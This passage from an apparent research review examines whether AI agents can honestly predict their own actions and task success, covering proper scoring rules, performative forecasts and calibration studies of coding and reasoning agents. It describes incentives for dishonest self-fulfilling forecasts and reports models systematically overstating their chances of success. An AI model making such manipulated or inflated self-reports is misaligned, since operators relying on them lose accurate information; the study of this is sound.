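Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether a better scoring rule could restore honesty. Their forecaster knows how outcomes respond to its forecasts and picks the forecast with the best expected score. They count a forecast as honest if it equals the forecaster's belief after making it, which makes it a fixed point. If the outcome's probability changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point. An agent that acts only when it forecasts less than a 50% chance of acting has no fixed point, so it cannot forecast its own action accurately.

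For every strictly proper score, there are situations where only one forecast is honest, meaning it equals the probability it brings about (a fixed point), yet some other forecast scores better. This holds even if the outcome's probability always changes by less than the forecast does. These situations are not rare. If the outcome's probability is a smooth function of the forecast, drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and honest.

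The dishonesty has a limit, though. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, if the slope of the response never exceeds $L$, the optimal forecast satisfies

$$|p-f(p)|\le L\,\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

If $L$ is below 1, the distance from the forecast $p$ to the only fixed point is at most $L/(1-L)$ times $|p-\tfrac12|$. The example with a slope of 0.25 meets both bounds exactly, with a gap of 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 and a distance of ⅓ × 0.15 = 0.05. No forecast is more than 0.5 from one half, so the gap is at most $L/2$. An experimenter who can show that forecasts barely affect behaviour therefore doesn't need to worry much about this incentive.

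For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the gap as small as they like with a different proper score, but the penalty for an error then varies enormously along the scale. In their construction, an error near 2/3 is penalized exponentially more than the same error near 1/2, so a model trained on this score may become inaccurate about probabilities near 1/2. They prove that every score that guarantees a small enough gap has a similar defect. With three or more outcomes, such as an agent that may comply, refuse or call a human colleague, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that does deter it in his model of yes-or-no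 forecasts.

A system that forecasts honestly may still have more than one forecast to choose from. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each becomes the true probability if published. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A system scored this way has a reason to avoid the 60% forecast but no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which probably leaves the bank solvent, to the 90% forecast, which probably ruins it.

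How a developer trains the model matters more than which proper score they use. Under any strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A method that treats past outcomes as given while it adjusts the forecast therefore favours 0.40 in the example, whereas reinforcement learning that rewards the forecast and the action together would favour 0.35. There is no particular reason to expect a model to exploit its Brier score if it hasn't been trained on it, though its stated forecast may still influence its actions.

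### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Some philosophers object that an agent can't sensibly assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that such probabilities are useless for making the decision, because a decision maker picks the act he likes most, however probable it is.

People often measure a probability by the odds at which somebody would bet, but an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the net gain, not the odds. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) illustrates this with an agent that would switch to act A for any gain above 4. The agent accepts a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, since it can do A and gain 5. It declines a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, since it would gain only 2. The ratio of price to prize is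 the same in both bets, so no betting rate describes when the agent will bet.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent that prefers A to B should pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that it will do A, because it can make sure it wins. If its betting rate is its probability, it must be certain that it will do A. B is then no longer a real possibility, so the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that probabilities for its own acts are useless to a deliberating agent and that it shouldn't calculate expected values from them, though he doesn't claim that having them is incoherent.

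Rabinowicz replies that the agent may doubt whether it will do A after taking the bet. Levi answers that taking the bet and doing A form a single option, which the agent is assumed to be able to carry out. Rabinowicz also gives a reply that is harder to answer. If offering a bet changes the probability of an act, the bet is a bad way to measure that probability, but it doesn't follow that there is no probability. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, makes the same point with an example. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. Hájek adds that a deliberating agent has evidence about what it will choose, including its past choices and present inclinations. It would be odd if its probabilities vanished when it started to deliberate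 and returned when it stopped, even though it had learned nothing that undermined them.

I think these replies are enough to reject a ban on self-prediction. Spohn's point about usefulness matters little here, because somebody other than the AI agent usually uses its forecast. But a Brier score is in effect a bet on the agent's own act, and it can distort what it measures, as the million dollars would.

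The objection applies to an experiment in which a model weighs whether to comply with a request, states a probability, and then decides, all in one conversation. It doesn't apply when Blandfort and Pawar ask in how many of 100 similar situations a model would give in, because the model has no decision to make at that moment. Levi explicitly allows an agent to assign probabilities to its own later choices and to other people's choices.

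The objection applies to forecasts of success if the agent is still choosing how to do the task. Suppose a coding agent thinks that one fix has an 80% chance of passing the tests and another has a 30% chance. If it puts its overall chance of passing at 60%, it has implicitly given itself a 60% chance of choosing the first fix, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. On the strict view, it may not state the 60% chance of passing either, although an employer would find that forecast sensible.

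### Designs that cut the influence

Rabinowicz considers a bet that the agent forgets immediately after making it, so that the bet gives the agent no extra motive to act. He regards this as a fiction for human beings, but it is easy to arrange for a language model. The experimenter asks for the forecast in a separate call and never shows it to the acting agent, as Barkan and colleagues did.

A separate call gives up whatever the acting agent learns along the way, including its reasoning about this particular request. It also leaves out the effect of a visible forecast, which matters if users will ask their agents for predictions in the same conversation. And it blocks the influence only within an experiment. If a developer later rewards both calls for a good joint score, training can make the model more predictable without any message passing between them. (Training on self-prediction can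 shift behaviour in other ways too, which the experiments on predicted behaviour take up.)

An experimenter can measure a forecast's influence on the action directly by planting forecasts. Suppose 800 runs are split at random into two sets of 400, and the text before the request contains a forecast of 20% in the first set and 80% in the second. If the agent acts in 35% of the first set and 50% of the second, the slope is 0.15 / 0.6, or 0.25. The difference is more than four standard errors if the runs are independent. A planted number may have a different effect from one that the model produced itself, so this experiment can check the size of the problem but can't correct for it.

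Asking the agent after it acts also prevents the forecast from influencing the outcome, provided the agent didn't expect the question. An agent that knows it will have to rate its work might choose an approach that is easy to rate. The main drawback is that an employer can't use the answer to decide whether to hand over the task. If the question is about behaviour, a model that can see the transcript can read what it did, and if the experimenter hides the transcript, the design amounts to a separate call made later. If the question is about success, the answer remains unknown until somebody runs the tests, and the reviewing agents of Kaddour and colleagues were far too optimistic even about finished patches.

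An outside forecaster can't influence the agent's action if the agent never sees its forecasts. Its score measures how predictable the agent is. To measure self-knowledge, the experimenter must compare that score with the score of the agent's own predictions, and the comparison is fair only if those predictions didn't influence the action either. Suppose an agent arbitrarily announces "0%" or "100%", each equally often, and then acts accordingly. It gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an outside forecaster that hasn't seen the announcement can expect no better than 0.25. An outside forecaster that sees the announcement also scores 0, so the agent's advantage came entirely from the announcement and not from better self-knowledge.

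## Experiments in which agents predict their own success

An agent has less control over whether it succeeds than over how it behaves, so its forecasts of success are less likely to be self-fulfilling.

### What researchers believed in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and defined two kinds of forecast. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, which the model estimates after writing that answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without reference to a particular answer. A small classifier attached to the model produces P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues trained it on questions that the model had answered many times, so that it would predict how often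 the model gets each question right.

When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest models' probabilities matched the observed frequencies well, and calibration improved with model size. P(True) was also well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC.

The P(IK) classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained only on trivia could still separate the mathematics and programming questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated. Models trained with human feedback also looked miscalibrated at first, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this on several tests. In both cases, the ranking of the questions was more robust than the probabilities themselves.

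These findings supported the view that language models can give useful estimates of whether they will succeed, that these estimates improve with model size, and that much of the remaining error comes from how the probabilities are scaled. However, most of the models had no chat training, the forecasts came from token probabilities or a trained classifier, and each task needed only one answer. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that the classifier might have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which are hard for the model itself. When they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data, the models were only somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's.

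### Python problems, forecast in advance

Barkan and colleagues used stated percentages from chat models in the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Python problems came from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but no instruction to avoid overconfidence.

Every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate. Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information about which problems they would solve. Barkan and colleagues chart the averages and AUROCs but don't give the values. Without the size of the gap between forecast and success rate, we can't tell whether any of the three readings of "dominant" is true.

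Self-knowledge also did not consistently improve with general ability. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

### Accepting and declining work

In their next experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed all its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

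The tasks came from two pools: 271 problems that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. There are 512 possible orders of nine successes and failures, and the experiment used each order once. The base rate is therefore 50% at every position in the sequence. (Two newer models got slightly modified pools.)

Suppose a model accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $b$ of those it can't. Its expected profit per contract is

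$$\tfrac12a-\tfrac12b=\tfrac12(a-b)$$

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines half of them at random. A model that told the pools apart perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract. Declining more contracts raises profit only if the model declines more of those it would have failed.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It could therefore already distinguish, to some extent, the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, but at first it accepted too many contracts to profit from this ability. GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Across all the models, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 had the largest gains, again mainly because they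 accepted fewer contracts. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

This is good evidence that an agent can do badly by misjudging its overall chances of success, even when its ranking of tasks is informative. It is weaker evidence of how well models rank ordinary tasks, because the two pools leave out the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed, which may well be the hardest to forecast.

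Experience also did little to improve the stated probabilities. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. However, the two-number bound can't show dominance when the base rate is 50%.

### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' choices fitted their forecasts, because sensible decisions based on inflated probabilities need a different remedy from bad decisions based on good ones. They grouped the choices by how much the model had earned so far, from −$8 to $8. In each group, they looked for a predicted probability of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a threshold.

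A threshold also reveals how much the model values money. Let $u(w)$ be the value it places on having earned $w$ dollars. At the threshold probability $p$, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A model with a threshold of 0.5 values the next dollar as much as the last one, while a model with a threshold of 0.8 values it a quarter as much and is therefore risk averse. All the models were risk averse, and all preferred more money to less. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, but were poor because those probabilities were too optimistic.

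The high thresholds may also reflect models correcting for their own overconfidence. A model that has learned that it succeeds only about 50% of the time when it forecasts 80% should accept contracts only when its forecast is above 80%, even if it is indifferent to risk. Choices and forecasts alone can't distinguish this correction from risk aversion. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did, which is consistent with both explanations.

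The format of the answers may also have made the models look more consistent than they were. Each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it generated the decision from text that included the probability. The prompt also told the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat any accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. Acceptance may have fallen partly because the models followed these instructions.

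### Longer coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each task. They had switched off hidden reasoning for the short problems, but they could leave it on here because the tasks were too long to solve before the first forecast. The models gave a forecast of their success after every tool call and another after submitting their work.

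All ten models were overconfident. Only four (GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 without reasoning) had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, so the lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain the poor forecasts on the short problems.

Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts of success before, during and after the work on the harder SWE-bench Pro. For the forecast after the work, they gave the finished patch to a reviewing agent built on the same model. They told another reviewing agent to search for bugs before giving its probability. The table adds UNC and the tightest lower bound on REL that the published numbers allow, which is the larger of the squared average gap and the Brier score minus UNC.

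| Model and moment | Mean forecast | Success rate | AUROC | Brier score | UNC | REL is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, before | 70% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, after | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, after a bug search | 61% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before | 99% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
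| Gemini 3 Pro, after | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, after a bug search | 62% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before | 64% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after a bug search | 47% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

All nine Brier scores are above UNC, so miscalibration dominates throughout on the baseline reading.

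For Gemini, the squared gap between the average prediction and the success rate is the largest part of the Brier score on all three readings. Even after a bug search, it makes up about two thirds of the score. The earlier result, with 22% success and 77% predicted, also holds if the measured success rate was low by chance. If the true rate were 30%, about two standard errors higher, the squared gap would be 0.22, still slightly larger than the uncertainty term (UNC) at 0.21.

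For the forecasts that GPT and Claude made after the work, REL probably doesn't exceed half of the Brier score. It would do so only if their resolution were above 0.027 and 0.017 respectively. The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 in the worked example had a resolution of 0.0225 with an AUROC of 0.665. GPT and Claude had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.55, which suggests that their resolution was too low.

On the self-knowledge reading, whether miscalibration is the larger fault depends on how much of the outcome is chance. Even if the forecasts made after the work had no resolution, miscalibration would be the larger fault as long as the irreducible part of the score was above 0.034 for Claude and 0.055 for GPT. Irreducible parts that large are plausible, since the estimates for other coding agents ranged from 0.054 to 0.100. After a bug search, the irreducible part would have to exceed 0.134 for Claude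 and 0.145 for GPT, or somewhat less if the forecasts have some resolution. Miscalibration may therefore no longer be the larger fault after the bug search, because the search removed so much of it.

### Why seeing the patch didn't help

For all three models, AUROC was lower for forecasts made after the work than for those made before it, even though the later forecasts came from a reviewer who could read the patch and the earlier ones from an agent that had seen only the task. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. GPT's AUROC before the work, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. If there were no real differences, AUROC would still be higher before the work for all three models about one time in eight. The results are therefore weak evidence that seeing the patch makes forecasts worse, and they do not support the idea that it helps much.

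Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. In the dark-mode example, the reviewer judged the faulty patch's logic to be sound and raised the estimated probability of success from 45% to 82%.

In another case, the instruction to search for bugs led a reviewer to the fault in a patch that failed. The patch, for the library catalogue OpenLibrary, added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to search for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

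This instruction could improve the Brier score by lowering all the forecasts, which reduces REL when they are too high, or by lowering them more for bad patches, which improves discrimination. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed, so nearly all the improvement came from lowering the forecasts overall. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger cuts for bad patches suggest that the bug search gave these two models new information, but neither difference is statistically significant. A bug search costs $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

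Kaddour and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve to GPT's ordinary reviews to correct their level. This lowered ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. A constant forecast of 35% would have an ECE at least as low, so this result shows only that the level was easy to correct.

Taking the higher of GPT's forecasts from before and after the work also improved AUROC but worsened calibration. AUROC rose to 0.68, the best of any method, but the Brier score was 0.41, the worst.

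GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, so the estimates don't show a general preference for a model's own work. Much of the miscalibration in these reviews may therefore come from how models judge code in general.

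### A published Murphy decomposition

Most studies report too little to separate REL from RES exactly. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 12 models on 38 kinds of task, from programming and chess to translation and moral judgment, divided into a Standard set and a Hard set. Each model answered a question and then, in the same reply, rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its effort, its ability to solve the task and its confidence that the answer was correct. Like P(True), these ratings are judgments about finished answers.

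The table shows the results on the Hard set for the six models whose success rates the paper reports. REL and RES come from the paper's decomposition, and UNC − RES is calculated from the success rate and RES. A low effort rating counts as a high forecast of success.

| Model | Success rate | REL, confidence | RES, confidence | UNC − RES, confidence | REL, effort | RES, effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
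| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.194 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.192 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 27.7% | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.177 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 0.248 | 0.011 | 0.184 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

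On the baseline reading, miscalibration dominates the confidence ratings of all six models, though only narrowly for Claude. On the majority reading, it dominates only for Llama. Of the six models not in the table, four smaller ones have a REL above 0.25. UNC cannot exceed 0.25, so miscalibration dominates for these four on all three readings, whatever their success rates.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the resolution of the confidence ratings as reasonable. It averages 0.020 across all 12 models on the Hard set, which is at most about a tenth of the outcome variance for most models in the table. The average reliability term (REL) is 0.202, about ten times as large.

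The reported average gaps between confidence ratings and accuracy show that nearly all the miscalibration on the Hard set is general optimism. GPT's confidence was 0.372 too high on average, and the square of that gap, 0.138, makes up most of its REL of 0.150. The squared average gap accounts for at least four fifths of REL for all 12 models, and for 97% or more for seven of them. Subtracting one constant from a model's ratings would therefore remove most of its miscalibration, but the right constant depends on the questions. On the Standard set, GPT's confidence was only 0.108 too high, so subtracting 0.372 would have made its forecasts much too low.

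In the two strongest results on the Standard set, GPT's and Claude's confidence ratings had better Brier scores than a constant forecast of each model's success rate, because their RES exceeded their REL. GPT's ratings had a REL of 0.013 and a RES of 0.018, and Claude's had a REL of 0.007 and a RES of 0.026.

### Why effort did better

On the Hard set, effort had an average REL of 0.042 and an average RES of 0.046, both better than those for confidence. The RES advantage is more trustworthy, because REL depends on how the ratings are converted to probabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set each model's lowest rating to 0 and its highest to 1, so a rating of 7 becomes 0.67 if a model's ratings run from 1 to 10, but 0.4 if they run from 5 to 10. RES depends only on which answers share a rating, so stretching the scale leaves it essentially unchanged.

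The most extreme value in the decomposition is a REL of 0.709, for Gemini's ratings of how a task affected its self-esteem on the Standard set. A likely cause is that nearly all these ratings were the lowest that Gemini gave, so the conversion turned them into forecasts of about 0% for questions that Gemini mostly answered correctly.

However, the conversion probably didn't create the overconfidence in the confidence ratings. If a model gives a 10 at least once, the conversion never raises a rating above its value as a plain percentage. An 8, for example, becomes 0.78 or less instead of 0.80. The conversion is therefore more likely to have hidden some overconfidence than to have added any.

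Effort's low REL on hard questions may be partly due to its scale. Effort ratings spread over the whole range, so the forecasts converted from them lie closer to the middle, which suits questions that models answer correctly 27% to 52% of the time. On the easier Standard set, the forecasts converted from Claude's effort ratings were 0.169 too low on average, and their REL was 0.041, compared with 0.007 for confidence.

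The effort rating's higher resolution is better evidence that it contains information about success that the models' confidence ratings leave out. Some of that information may be about the type of task. The sets mix tasks with very different success rates, so a model can gain resolution by reporting more effort on mathematics than on trivia, without knowing which mathematics questions it will fail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort and the related ratings kept most of their predictive value after they controlled for outside ratings of difficulty, so task type probably doesn't explain all of the higher resolution.

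Effort ratings were also useful when models made them before answering. Claude's accuracy on hard questions was 28.2% when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline questions, its accuracy on the hard ones it answered was 35.2% if it first rated its confidence and 39.4% if it first rated the effort it would need. Gemini hardly declined any questions, and its accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% in all these conditions.

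### Tasks that combine two skills

An agent may accurately predict its success at arithmetic and at history but misjudge tasks that need both. Suppose it solves 70% of the questions in each subject, and a combined task requires a correct answer in both. If its successes in the two subjects are independent, it will solve 49% of the combined tasks. An agent that forecasts 70% for these tasks is 21 percentage points too optimistic.

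*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models on 112 tasks covering every pairing of eight domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none solved as many as 54% of the tasks. Each model's average confidence therefore exceeded its success rate by at least 19 percentage points, so the reliability term of the Brier score (REL) is at least 0.036 for each. This confirms that the models were overconfident but does not confirm or rule out any of the readings.

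Wang's main measure is the compositional calibration error:

$$\text{CCE}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(|\hat p_{\cap}-\text{Acc}_{\cap}|-|\hat p_a-\text{Acc}_a|\Big)$$

The first term is the gap between forecast and accuracy on a combined task, and the second is the gap in one of its domains. CCE therefore measures how much worse the forecasts are on combined tasks than in a single domain, so a model that is 40 points too optimistic everywhere would score zero.

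The high CCE values, from 0.434 to 0.758, are hard to interpret. Wang ran the models at temperature 0, where repeated runs of a short task usually agree, so accuracy on one combined task is likely to be close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model solves half the combined tasks, cannot predict which, and reports 50% confidence on each. The first term is then 0.5 for every task. If the other term compares averages over many questions, it can be close to zero, and this calibrated model gets a CCE of about 0.5. A high CCE may therefore reflect poor discrimination as well as miscalibration. CCE also uses absolute gaps, which reward confidence reports that are more extreme than warranted.

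The single-domain questions are more informative about how the models compare with the baseline. Wang reports a mean Brier score of 0.315 on them. A model that always forecast its own success rate would get a score equal to its UNC, which is at most 0.25, so on average the models did worse than these constant forecasts would have.

In *MIRROR*'s tasks with several steps, models often went ahead alone in their weak domains and got the answer wrong, and telling them their own calibration scores made no significant difference. When an outside program used the scores to decide which parts of a task the models could do alone, the rate of such failures fell from 60% to 14%. Some of this drop is automatic, because a part that the program takes away from a model can't count as a failure. These results are compatible with the finding that models act rationally on their forecasts, despite the apparent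 conflict. Barkan and colleagues asked for a probability immediately before each decision, whereas Wang measured self-knowledge in separate conversations. A model may use a probability it has just written and ignore what it would have said if asked.

### Agents that forecast their own experiments

The most favourable results for agents come from newer models and a different kind of task. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. The agents proposed 415 small experiments based on the papers. For each, the agent named a statistic and a threshold, and gave the probability that the result would pass it. A separate agent then ran the experiments.

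Unlike success at a coding task, this event depends on somebody else's work, although the forecasting agent designs the test and sets the threshold. The forecast is therefore about the agent's own proposal more than its ability, and a result below the threshold may still be a useful finding.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the event rate from the other six papers. The table compares each model's Brier score with the UNC of its own experiments. UNC minus the Brier score equals RES − REL, so a positive difference means that the model's forecasts beat a constant forecast of the event rate in its own experiments.

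| Model | Event rate | UNC | Brier score | RES − REL | Forecasts on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.040 | too high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.026 | too low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.051 | too low |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.041 | too high |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | −0.045 | too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.047 | too high |

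Resolution exceeds miscalibration for five of the six models, so the claim that miscalibration dominates fails on the baseline reading. It holds only for GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models. Each row is based on 65 to 70 experiments, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The two Claude models stated probabilities that were too low, so not every agent is overconfident. Whether an agent's forecasts are too high or too low may depend on how strict a test it chose. Astra and Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is harder than requiring the measured value to pass. The events they predicted occurred less often, and they didn't lower their forecasts enough to match.

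Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to forecast the same events from only the paper and the five written proposals. The agents that had designed the experiments, searched the literature and in some cases read the code scored 0.006 better, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. This result doesn't clearly show that the agents knew more about their experiments than an outside reader could learn from the proposals. But the proposals had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, which limits how much private knowledge the original agents could have had.

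As an outside forecaster of Luna's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.170, better than Luna's own 0.251, so much of Luna's error was avoidable. Over the whole set, the average of all six outside forecasters' probabilities scored 0.179, also better than the agents' own 0.192.

The models, the kind of event and the person or agent doing the work all changed together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the difference, or whether newer models have learned to predict their own success. In a fair test, the same new models would forecast their results on coding tasks that they solve about a third of the time.

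### The results side by side

The table covers the studies of stated forecasts and ratings. A blank cell means that the study prints no usable figure.

| Study | Event | When asked | Mean forecast | Base rate | Discrimination | Readings on which miscalibration dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, short problems | Python code passes tests | before | above the base rate | | AUROC above 0.5 for most models | not settled |
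| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Python code passes tests | before | above 50% | 50% | | not settled |
| Barkan and colleagues, long tasks | patch passes tests | throughout and after | above the base rate | | | not settled |
| Kaddour and colleagues | patch passes tests | before | 64–99% | 22–35% | AUROC 0.53–0.64 | baseline for all models; all three for Gemini |
| Kaddour and colleagues | patch passes tests | after | 61–77% | 22–35% | AUROC 0.51–0.58 | baseline for all models; all three for Gemini |
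| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, six models, Hard set | answer is correct | after | 48–86% (rescaled) | 27–52% | RES 0.011–0.045 | baseline for all six; all three for Llama 3.3 70B |
| Wang, combined tasks | answer is correct | before | above 73% | below 54% | | not settled |
| Kanke | experiment passes its threshold | before | | 20–55% | RES above REL for five of six models | baseline for GPT-6 Luna only |

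Among models whose success rate is known, miscalibration dominates on all three readings only for those that succeed less than 30% of the time. When the success rate is low, a high forecast can be further off, and UNC is smaller. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28% of the Hard set and had a REL of 0.046, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 27% and had a REL of 0.248. Their success rates are nearly the same, so most of the difference in REL comes from their forecasts.

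## Confidence reported during a task

An agent that works for dozens of steps can state a new probability of success after each one. An operator could use these forecasts to stop a failing run early or call in a person. For most of the coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested, forecasts made after submitting the work did not separate successes from failures significantly better than forecasts made after the first tool call, even though the agents had more information by the end.

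### The target at each step

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines what a mid-task confidence should track. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the run eventually succeeds. The confidence $c_t$ should then satisfy

$$c_t\approx P(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

Several earlier training methods instead score confidence against the correctness of the current answer or step. That works poorly for long tasks because many routes can lead to success. An agent looking for a mug may check the cupboard or the sink first, and neither choice is an error.

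Even if every step had one right answer, an employer couldn't predict how a run will end from step confidence alone. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and any error makes the run fail. The agent then succeeds in 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its runs. If it reports 98% confidence at every step, it is perfectly calibrated for the steps, but that figure is 31 percentage points too high for the whole task. If the agent can recover from some errors, its success rate is higher than 67%, but the employer can't calculate how much higher from the step probabilities.

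### Why the step number can beat the agent

Hathidara tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the model received the task, a log of its actions, a description of its current surroundings and a list of permitted actions. It chose one action and rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Each attempt lasted at most 30 steps. Over several attempts at each of 128 test tasks, the untrained agent succeeded 20.1% of the time.

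The simplest way to score these numbers is to label every step with the outcome of its run and compare all the steps from successful runs with all the steps from failed ones. This gave a pooled AUROC of 0.740, lower than the 0.817 obtained by scoring steps only on their position, with earlier steps scored higher.

The rule does well because failed runs last longer. Successful runs made up 20.1% of the attempts but only 5.7% of the steps, so failed runs must have been about four times as long on average. Most late steps therefore come from failed runs.

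A small invented example shows the effect. One run succeeds after two steps, and another fails after ten. Number the steps from 0 and score each one by its number with a minus sign. There are 2 × 10 = 20 pairs of a successful step and a failed step:

- The successful run's step 0 ties with the failed run's step 0 and beats the other nine, which gives 9.5.
- The successful run's step 1 loses to step 0, ties with step 1 and beats the other eight, which gives 8.5.

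The AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. An agent that started at 90% confidence and dropped five points per step, whatever happened, would also get 0.90. If we compare only the first two steps of each run, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

The step number is still evidence of whether a run will succeed, so a good forecaster should use it. In the example, someone who knows only the step number should forecast a 50% chance of success at steps 0 and 1 and 0% from step 2 onwards, because a run that is still going by then always fails. These forecasts have a REL of zero and a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.139 for a constant forecast of the base rate. But an employer can count steps without asking the agent, so the agent's confidence is useful only if it adds information beyond the step count.

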